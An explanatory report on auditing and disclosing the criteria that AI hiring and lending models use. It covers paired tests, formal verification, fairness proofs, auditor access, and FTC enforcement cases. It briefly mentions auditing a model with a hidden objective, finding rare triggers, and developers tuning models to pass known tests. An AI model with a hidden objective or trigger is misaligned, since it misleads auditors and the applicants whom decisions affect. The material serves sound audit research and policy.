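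Auditors need to count changes in both directions. If 30 applicants gain approval and 30 lose it, the approval rate stays the same even though 2% of decisions changed.

If a model can give different decisions on the same application, the auditor can measure how often this happens by submitting each unaltered application twice. If 1% of these identical pairs get different decisions, about 30 of the 3,000 altered pairs would differ even if religion had no effect. The auditor can then test only whether changing the religion causes more differences than resubmitting the same application does. Keeping the software unchanged and processing one application at a time can remove much of this noise, but the results then apply to the model only under those conditions.

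This arithmetic works only if the auditor draws the cases at random from the population the claim describes. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the results otherwise reflect the auditor's choice of inputs. They also warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem.

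### Changing one thing in a text

In a table, a tester can change one number and leave the other columns alone, but a résumé has no column for gender. Suppose a résumé says "she," mentions captaining a women's rowing team, and explains an employment gap as maternity leave. If the tester changes only the pronoun, the résumé describes a man who captained the women's team, and the model may respond to that oddity. If the tester also removes the team and the leave, the résumé loses evidence of leadership and gains an unexplained gap. No single text describes "the same applicant, but male," so the tester has to decide which details count as part of gender.

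Similarly, a first name chosen to suggest race may also suggest age, religion or social class. Having a language model rewrite the whole résumé makes the text more natural but changes its wording, and Xu and colleagues found that screening models respond to wording.

A tester can limit the claim to what the edit supports, for example "replacing the first name with one from this list" instead of "changing the applicant's gender." The tester can also make a control edit that should be irrelevant, such as swapping one woman's name for another. If those swaps change 2% of decisions and swaps from women's to men's names change 3%, most of the effect seems to come from changing names at all. Several different edits for the same attribute give even better evidence, because they are unlikely to share the same side effects.

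### Proving a property for every input in a region

A formal proof can cover every input in a region, including ones that nobody has submitted. A program called a verifier takes a network, a region and a property. It proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Suppose an input x can be anywhere from 2 to 4, and a lender wants to prove that the score stays above zero. The network calculates

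h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), score = h₁ − h₂

The score is always 1 in this region, but a simple verifier works only with ranges. It calculates that h₁ is between 2 and 4 and h₂ is between 1 and 3, so the score is at least 2 − 3 = −1, which is too low to prove that the score is positive. The verifier can then split the region into four pieces. In the piece from 2 to 2.5, h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ is at most 1.5, so the score is at least 0.5. The other three pieces give the same bound, which completes the proof.

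Splitting each of ten inputs into four would give over a million pieces. Better verifiers calculate tighter ranges and split only where they need to, but verification still tends to get harder quickly as the network and the region grow.

An annual competition tracks the progress of these tools. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven entered in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The runner-up's makers built their tool in two months with an AI coding assistant.

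The networks are small by current standards. One that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions has 13,000 weights. The vision transformers, which are the closest in design to language models, have 68,000 to 76,000. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. Karvonen and Marks's largest hiring model has 27 billion weights, over 350,000 times as many as the vision transformers.

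The regions also tend to be small. For the vision transformers, a typical problem is to prove that the label of one photograph stays the same if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1/255 of the full range. Such a proof doesn't cover other photographs or show which features produced the label. Even when networks are trained to be easy to verify, verifiers can't prove stability for every image the network classifies correctly. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but a verifier could prove the correct answer stable for only 66.0%. For another 6.6%, it reached no result within the 1,000 seconds allowed per image.

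For text, the competition includes a classifier with about 4,000 weights that receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers derived from a language model's output. Its designers paraphrased each sentence, found the smallest box that contained all the paraphrases' numbers, and asked for a proof that every point in the box gets the same label. Another paraphrase could fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, so a résumé screener built this way would still depend on an unproven first step.

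Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the competition's fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Verifiers often calculate with exact numbers, while the network in use rounds them, so their results can differ in very close cases. The organizers want to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

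### Proving individual fairness

Some researchers have used verifiers on individual fairness, a property closer to what disclosure rules are about. It requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same or nearly the same decision. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) introduced what seems to be the first method for proving this for every possible input to a neural network. *Fairify* (2022) divides the inputs into regions, removes the parts of the network that are inactive in each, and returns either a proof or a pair of such people whom the network treats differently. It was designed for networks in actual use and was evaluated on 25 of them.

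Proofs that cover all inputs have been hard to scale to larger networks. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) describes earlier such methods as limited to a few dozen hidden neurons. Its method handles networks orders of magnitude larger by guaranteeing fairness over distributions of people rather than for every input. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) begins training from a network that Fairify has proved fair for all inputs.

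*FairProof* (2024) gives an individual applicant a zero-knowledge proof about a committed network. The proof guarantees that the decision would stay the same for any values of the protected attributes, as long as the applicant's other details changed by less than a stated amount. The applicant could check this without seeing the weights.

These proofs are most informative when the network receives the protected attribute, because they can then show that the attribute makes no difference to the output. A network that never receives race passes automatically if the two people's other details are identical. The postcode lender would pass, since it gives two people from the same postcode the same score whatever their group.

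### Proofs built on a mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a proposed explanation of how a network works by turning it into a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models gave more attention to larger numbers and copied the number that got the most. Raising a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4.

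The proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. To limit computation, a proof keeps the parts of the model that the account explains and assumes the worst possible value for everything else. If the answer for an input is still right, the unexplained parts can't make it wrong.

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
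| Use part of the account | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole account | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use the whole account with further simplifications | 28.3% | 2 million |

The account alone therefore guarantees correct answers for about 70% of inputs, although the models are almost always right. The remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean the account is wrong, because when Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the model at once, the worst-case errors multiplied and became far larger than the real ones. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger networks, which have more layers for errors to pass through.

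*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents these proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network's mechanism, since a more faithful explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. In principle, an employer could use the same method to prove that a screener's decisions match a written rule for at least 95% of possible applications. The employer would first have to define the rule and the set of applications exactly. So far, the method has worked on toy tasks. Even a good guarantee wouldn't show that the named mechanism is the only one the network uses, as with the many circuits in the XOR network.

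### Why "only these criteria" is different

A model uses only the stated criteria if any two applications with the same values for those criteria always get the same output. A single pair with different outputs can disprove a claim that the model uses only those criteria. If two résumés list the same license, experience and education but get different scores, and the difference persists when the tester repeats the run, then something else affected the score, even if the tester doesn't know what it was.

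No number of matching pairs can prove the claim. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a method that only queries the model may need to try a number of texts proportional to the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, and a résumé has hundreds of tokens. The tester also can't check features one at a time, because the claim covers features that nobody has thought of. The paper suggests restricting the inputs to texts with a fixed structure, so that a finite number of cases covers all of them.

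A developer can also make the claim true by design. Suppose a fixed program copies five numbers from an application form, and the model receives nothing else. If the calculation has no random step, two applicants with the same five numbers will get the same score. This is true of both a simple scorecard and a neural network with a billion weights that nobody can interpret. A lender could therefore prove that its model uses only those five numbers, even if it can't explain how the model uses them.

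Claims about a model's criteria are harder to prove when the criteria come from text. If a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a résumé and a formula scores the answers, as in Butler and colleagues' method, the employer can prove that the score depends only on those ten answers. They allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different scores, which limits how much other information can affect the score. But the answers might still depend on unstated features of the text. To prove that the score depends only on the criteria themselves, the employer would need a reliable way to measure them without the language model, such as looking up a license number in an official register.

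### What auditors need to see

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information such as the code, the training data and the developer's own test results. When they wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of leading commercial models had mostly had black-box access.

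Casper and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, and can't tell whether an answer came from the model or from a filter around it. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most and use them to guide the search. This is more likely to find a rare trigger, such as the club, than sampling inputs. Similarly, in the test with a hidden objective, only the team limited to sending messages failed.

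*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on queries, because they show how the actual system behaves and work for any kind of model. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. What they need depends on the claim. A paired test requires no model access beyond queries, but it does require a random sample of real applications, which the deployer has and an outsider usually doesn't. Checking that a list of inputs is complete requires the code and the hidden prompts, and access to the weights can't replace them.

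Developers often object that white-box access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work at a secure site under legal agreements. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether "independently audited" refers to a search of the model's internals or to a few hundred queries.

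### When a certificate stops being valid

A certificate describes one version of a system. Retraining can change what the model relies on, as D'Amour and colleagues found. A new prompt or a lower-precision copy of the weights can also change decisions. Yadav and colleagues warn that a company could pass an audit with one model and then switch to another. A published commitment would expose the switch, but only for the parts it covers, so a commitment to the weights alone would not reveal that an employer had rewritten the prompt.

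Some claims remain true after an update. If the new version also receives only the same five numbers, it still uses nothing else, and a monotonic constraint still holds if the developer imposes it again. But the developer has to repeat paired tests and proofs about particular weights.

A bound from a paired test can also become false while the model stays the same. Suppose the tested change alters decisions for 5% of self-employed applicants and nobody else. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, the change alters 0.05% of all decisions, so a certified limit of 0.1% holds. If the lender starts advertising to freelancers and the self-employed share rises to 20%, the change alters 1% of all decisions, ten times the limit.

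A formal proof doesn't depend on how common each kind of applicant is, but new applicants may fall outside the range it covers. If a lender has proved a property for debts of up to 60% of income, the proof doesn't cover someone whose debts are at 70%. The lender can automatically check whether each application is within the range. For a paired test, the lender has to draw a new sample from current applicants.

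## What could a developer truthfully write in a disclosure?

A company that has tested its model still has to describe the results. Whether the description is lawful may depend on its accuracy, what evidence the company had when it wrote it, and what the company knew or intended.

Under US consumer protection law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A vendor that says "names don't affect our scores" without such a basis could therefore break the law even if later tests show the claim is true.

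A company's knowledge matters more under some other laws. To prove fraud, a plaintiff usually has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. In Massachusetts, a company that violates the consumer protection law may owe civil penalties if it knew or should have known it was doing so. Regulation B excuses a wrong reason on a credit denial notice if the mistake resulted from a clerical or software error that the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent. A lender that never checked whether its reasons were accurate would struggle to use this defense.

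### Three enforcement cases

Of three recent US cases about AI systems, two concerned accuracy, bias or training data, and one concerned a model's criteria.

In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision of lacking evidence that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and couldn't be fooled by a photograph. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the "millions" of faces it advertised. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the final settlement to January 2025. The case did not concern which facial features the software uses.

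It still has implications for words like "uses." Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that people disagree about what makes software biased. Because IntelliVision hadn't specified a meaning, he argued, it needed evidence for every interpretation a reasonable consumer might adopt, including equal error rates across groups. Ferguson, who later became FTC chairman, based this on FTC policies from 1984. "Our model does not use race" is similarly ambiguous. By the same reasoning, a lender that only means "our model does not receive race" should write that, or have evidence for the broader claim too.

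The FTC's *Decision and Order* on IntelliVision bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it already has reliable test results to support them. The company must record the date and method of each test, the source and number of images, and any information that contradicts the results. The FTC says each violation of a final order can cost up to $51,744.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on abstracts of research papers, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text. When the students tested the model on non-academic text, some written by humans and some by AI, its best accuracy was 74.5%.

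Workado's advertisements also told customers that the model looked for patterns such as "repetitive words, lack of natural flow, and generic tone." The FTC quoted this description but challenged only the accuracy claim. Its final *Decision and Order* of August 2025 likewise covers claims about how effectively the product detects AI content. Workado could arguably repeat the description without breaching the order, although the general ban on deception would still apply.

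The case that did concern criteria involved the student lender Earnest, which agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which sets out the settlement, alleges that employees chose reasons for refusals from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some factors Earnest's models used, such as the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into that model.

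At least one of Earnest's lending models began as a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen. Earnest could have listed those criteria accurately, so some of the alleged errors came from a badly designed form, not from the difficulty of understanding a neural network.

The settlement also distinguishes "inputs," which a model considers, from "weighted inputs," which affect its score. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending and to check that every reason on every notice is accurate.

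None of the three cases went to trial. IntelliVision and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and Earnest denied them. The cases show what regulators are willing to challenge, but they are not court rulings on what a company must know about its model.

### Do companies publish the disclosures at all?

Few employers in New York City seem to publish the documents that Local Law 144 requires. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for them from 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. An outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer is hiding a covered tool or doesn't have one.

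The city has had the same difficulty. The state comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. According to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

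Published audits vary too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules let auditors decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. An employer can also leave certain periods out of the data if it discloses the omission. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) review audits for the auditing firm Eticas and list data reliability among the problems.

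These checks mostly concern missing documents and differences between groups. Better enforcement would produce more notices, but someone would still have to test whether the model uses the criteria they list.

### Rewriting "evaluates only skills and experience"

Suppose a vendor tells job applicants that its language model "evaluates only skills and experience." The vendor could replace this claim with separate statements, each supported by a different kind of evidence. The figures below are invented.

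| Rewritten line | What it reports |
|---|---|
| The model receives your résumé, the job description and the instructions printed below. It receives nothing else. | Input |
| We instructed the model to score skills and experience relevant to the job. | Intention |
| In October 2026, we tested 3,000 randomly chosen applications from the past year for office jobs in New York. Removing a required skill lowered the score of 91% of them. Removing an irrelevant line of the same length lowered the score of 12%. | Test result |
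| In the same sample, replacing the first name with another from our list changed 0.8% of shortlisting decisions. Submitting the same résumé twice changed 0.7%. | Test result |
| In the same sample, rewording the résumé without changing the qualifications changed 6% of decisions. | Test result |
| We estimate that listed skills and years of experience account for 70% of the variation in scores. We calculated this by fitting a simple formula to the 3,000 scores. | Estimate |
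| We do not know what accounts for the rest. We have not tested the effect of dialect or college names, or any jobs outside New York. | Unknown |

The revised disclosure omits "only" because the vendor's own test disproved that claim. Rewording résumés changed far more decisions than resubmitting them unchanged did, so the model responds to something besides skills and experience. Any effect of names is too small to distinguish from the model's ordinary variation, but the figures don't prove that it is zero.

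The 70% estimate is weaker evidence than it may seem. If people with more skills write longer résumés, the formula could attribute an effect of length to skills. The vendor therefore has to name the method, and the test that removed a skill is better evidence that the model relies on skills.

The line about instructions is true even if the model ignores them, so it can't support a claim about what the model does. It may still have legal value. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output contrary to their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. It adds that truthful statements about the model's aims may prevent the deception. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, disputes the FTC's authority to adopt such a policy.

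### Rewriting a lender's reasons

A lender might send a notice with three reasons: "excessive debts," "insufficient credit history" and "length of employment." Suppose the lender then investigates the decision and rewrites the notice as follows.

| Original | Rewritten line | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model received the twelve items listed on the next page. | Input |
| None | We built the model to predict whether a borrower will miss three payments within two years. | Intention |
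| Excessive debts | Your debts are 55% of your income. This raised your estimated risk the most, compared with 50 applicants who barely qualified in September 2026. We calculated this with Shapley values. | Estimate |
| Insufficient credit history | Your credit history is two years long. By the same calculation, this raised your estimated risk second most. | Estimate |
| Length of employment | Deleted, because its contribution was close to zero. | |
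| None | On December 1, 2026, we reran your application with debts of 45% of income and changed nothing else. The model approved it. | Test result for this application |
| None | We have not tested whether credit history stands in for age. We do not know whether a future version of the model would approve you. | Unknown |

The lender can now defend each reason, but only for the comparison it names. With another reference group, credit history might have come first.

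The rewritten notice gives the applicant more information than the original because it includes the applicant's own figures. In a hiring example from Kerry Thornhill's comment for Contestability, an employer notifies a job applicant that it rejected them for having four recorded months of experience when it required twelve. The job applicant can then check whether the record is right and whether the employer applied its rule correctly.

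### Advice about what to change

The rerun with lower debts is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that these explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and that a company can provide them without explaining the model's internals. The EU court made a similar suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

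Many changes might reverse a decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for a small one. Their method searches for an altered application x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y is the score the applicant needs. The first term is large if the altered application misses that score, and a high value of λ gives a miss more weight. The second term, d, measures how much the application has changed. One way to calculate d is to divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies among people, then add up the results.

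Suppose the applicant could qualify either by reducing debts by 10 percentage points or by having six more years of credit history. If debts typically vary by 10 points and credit history by four years, the distances are 10/10 = 1 and 6/4 = 1.5, so the method selects reducing debts. If debts typically vary by only 5 points, the first distance becomes 2, and the same applicant, under the same model, is advised to wait six years for a longer credit history.

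This is one of the problems that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan discuss in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Statistics about a population don't show how hard a change would be for a particular person. They identify three other assumptions:

- A change to an input corresponds to something the person can do. But a better-paid new job, for example, also resets the applicant's time in the job.
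- The change affects only this decision. An applicant who cancels health insurance to pay off debts may get the loan but be worse off.
- The model is stable, responds in a consistent direction and gives only yes-or-no results. If the lender retrains the model, the applicant may do everything it suggested and still be refused. If the score falls again at very low debts, an applicant who pays off too much may also be refused. And a bare approval may come with a high interest rate.

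Barocas and colleagues also point out that a company has considerable power when it chooses which changes to mention. To choose well, it would need to know more about each person's life, which could mean collecting more private information.

The lender can avoid some of these problems by keeping the result of the rerun separate from advice. It can check the fact that "the model would have approved you on December 1 with debts of 45%," but "Reduce your debts to 45% and we will approve you" is a promise about a future decision. The lender could make that promise honestly if it agreed to honor it for, say, six months, provided the applicant's other details stayed the same.

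### Would anyone read it?

Most applicants won't read a seven-line table about test samples. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A short statement can still be accurate. The hiring vendor could write, "An AI model scored your résumé. We told it to consider skills and experience, but our tests show that wording also affects its scores." The full table could go on a linked page for regulators, journalists and applicants who want to challenge a decision.

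Developers may not be good at writing such statements. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) asked 124 graduate students, most with some work experience, to explain a model that detects an eye disease from photographs. Each student received one of six policies, written as either a single sentence or a detailed list of requirements. Two of the policies said their purpose was to preserve people's dignity, two said it was to help people work with AI, and two gave no purpose.

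Almost all the students (98%) highlighted parts of the photographs, often without saying how to interpret the highlights. Most intended their explanations for nurses, doctors or patients, but the researchers judged only 2% of the explanations clear and accessible to nontechnical users. The detailed policy asked for an eighth-grade reading level but made no detectable difference to clarity. It did make students more likely to disclose the model's limitations and explain how to report harm, though compliance with these requirements was still low. The stated purpose made little difference.

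The students were also poor judges of their own work. Of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear, the researchers agreed with two. The students had about eight hours for the task and no training in medical communication, and the grading required them only to discuss compliance. Professionals with more time might do better. Still, the results suggest that a regulator can get more items into a disclosure by listing them, but should require companies to test the wording on its intended readers.

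Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three fallacies in rules that require developers to describe their training data:

- **Specification:** the rule may not require the information needed to achieve its goal. California makes developers of generative AI state whether their data includes personal information, but this doesn't tell a particular person whether the data includes theirs.
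- **Enforcement:** nobody may check that the disclosures are accurate. It is very hard to verify a description of training data by querying the finished model.
- **Impact:** even an accurate disclosure may not change what companies do or what the public understands.

Disclosures about criteria can fail in the same ways. A list of inputs doesn't explain why an applicant was refused, and New York has struggled to enforce its notices. But outsiders can check some statements about criteria more easily than they can check a description of training data. An auditor with access to the vendor's model and a sample of applications can repeat the rewording test.

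In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) also argues that disclosing variables and weights isn't enough, because it doesn't reveal proxies. Yoo wants companies to disclose their training data, their tests before release and their evaluations afterward. A list of variables can also make a model look more unfair than it is, because a developer may include race to correct for biased training data.

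### Does careful wording let companies off too easily?

A company could abuse qualified statements. It could write "we have not tested the effect of dialect" every year, which would be true but help no one. It could also choose tests it expects to pass, or hide one bad result among dozens of harmless ones. Shen and colleagues cite the argument that such "transparency-washing" can serve large technology companies by creating an illusion of change.

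Regulators can also punish bold claims more easily. Workado published a figure, 98%, that the FTC could compare with test results. If Workado had written "accuracy varies and we have not measured it for marketing text," the FTC would have had a weaker case, but customers would have had less reason to trust the tool.

The best reply is that, as well as careful wording, a law can require particular tests and forbid companies from using a model whose decisions they can't explain. US credit law already implies that ban, and Earnest's settlement requires annual tests for unfair lending and validation of the reasons for refusals. Under such rules, a company that writes "unknown" still has work to finish before it uses the model. Without them, the objection seems right, because the company can leave the answer as "unknown".

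A regulator would also need to choose the most important tests, or make companies publish their test plans before they see the results. Companies should have to keep evidence that contradicts their claims, as the FTC's orders require. But these duties might force a lender to give up a more accurate model because it can't explain the model's individual refusals, and a small employer might not be able to afford the tests.

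### Who should sign?

A developer can sign statements about how it trained the model, what it intended the model to evaluate, and the results of its own tests. It usually can't vouch for how the model behaves on a deployer's applicants or with instructions the deployer adds later. The deployer can sign statements about the actual inputs, the approval cutoff, and tests on its own applicants, but it may need the developer's help to explain individual outputs. Both would have to sign many disclosures, each for its own part.

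The Workado case shows the risk of relying on someone else's result. Workado used the students' figure for academic text to advertise a product for other kinds of text. A deployer that repeats a developer's test result should therefore state the population tested and the date of the result.

Requiring a signature achieves little if nobody checks for it. According to the attorney general, Earnest's own policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but its compliance officer never received any. The FTC requires more of Workado, which must submit annual compliance reports for four years, each signed by an official under penalty of perjury.

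An independent assessor could repeat the company's tests and examine its code. Two groups, including the privacy organization EPIC, asked the FTC to require third-party testing of Workado's tool. The FTC declined because it considered the duty to have reliable evidence sufficient. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its supporting evidence online, but the final order doesn't include it. Customers can't demand Workado's evidence, though the FTC can.

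California began creating a system for independent AI assessors in 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from conducting "covered AI audits". OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California's rules might conflict with them.

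Senate Bill 813 concerns potential safety risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*, so it isn't aimed at checking whether a hiring notice is true. Both laws, as Xinhua describes them, cover audits of the internal systems or procedures that a company needs to comply with state law. A review of a vendor's claim about skills and experience would probably qualify only if some other California law required it. Even then, an assessor might check that the vendor had a procedure for testing its claims without repeating the tests.
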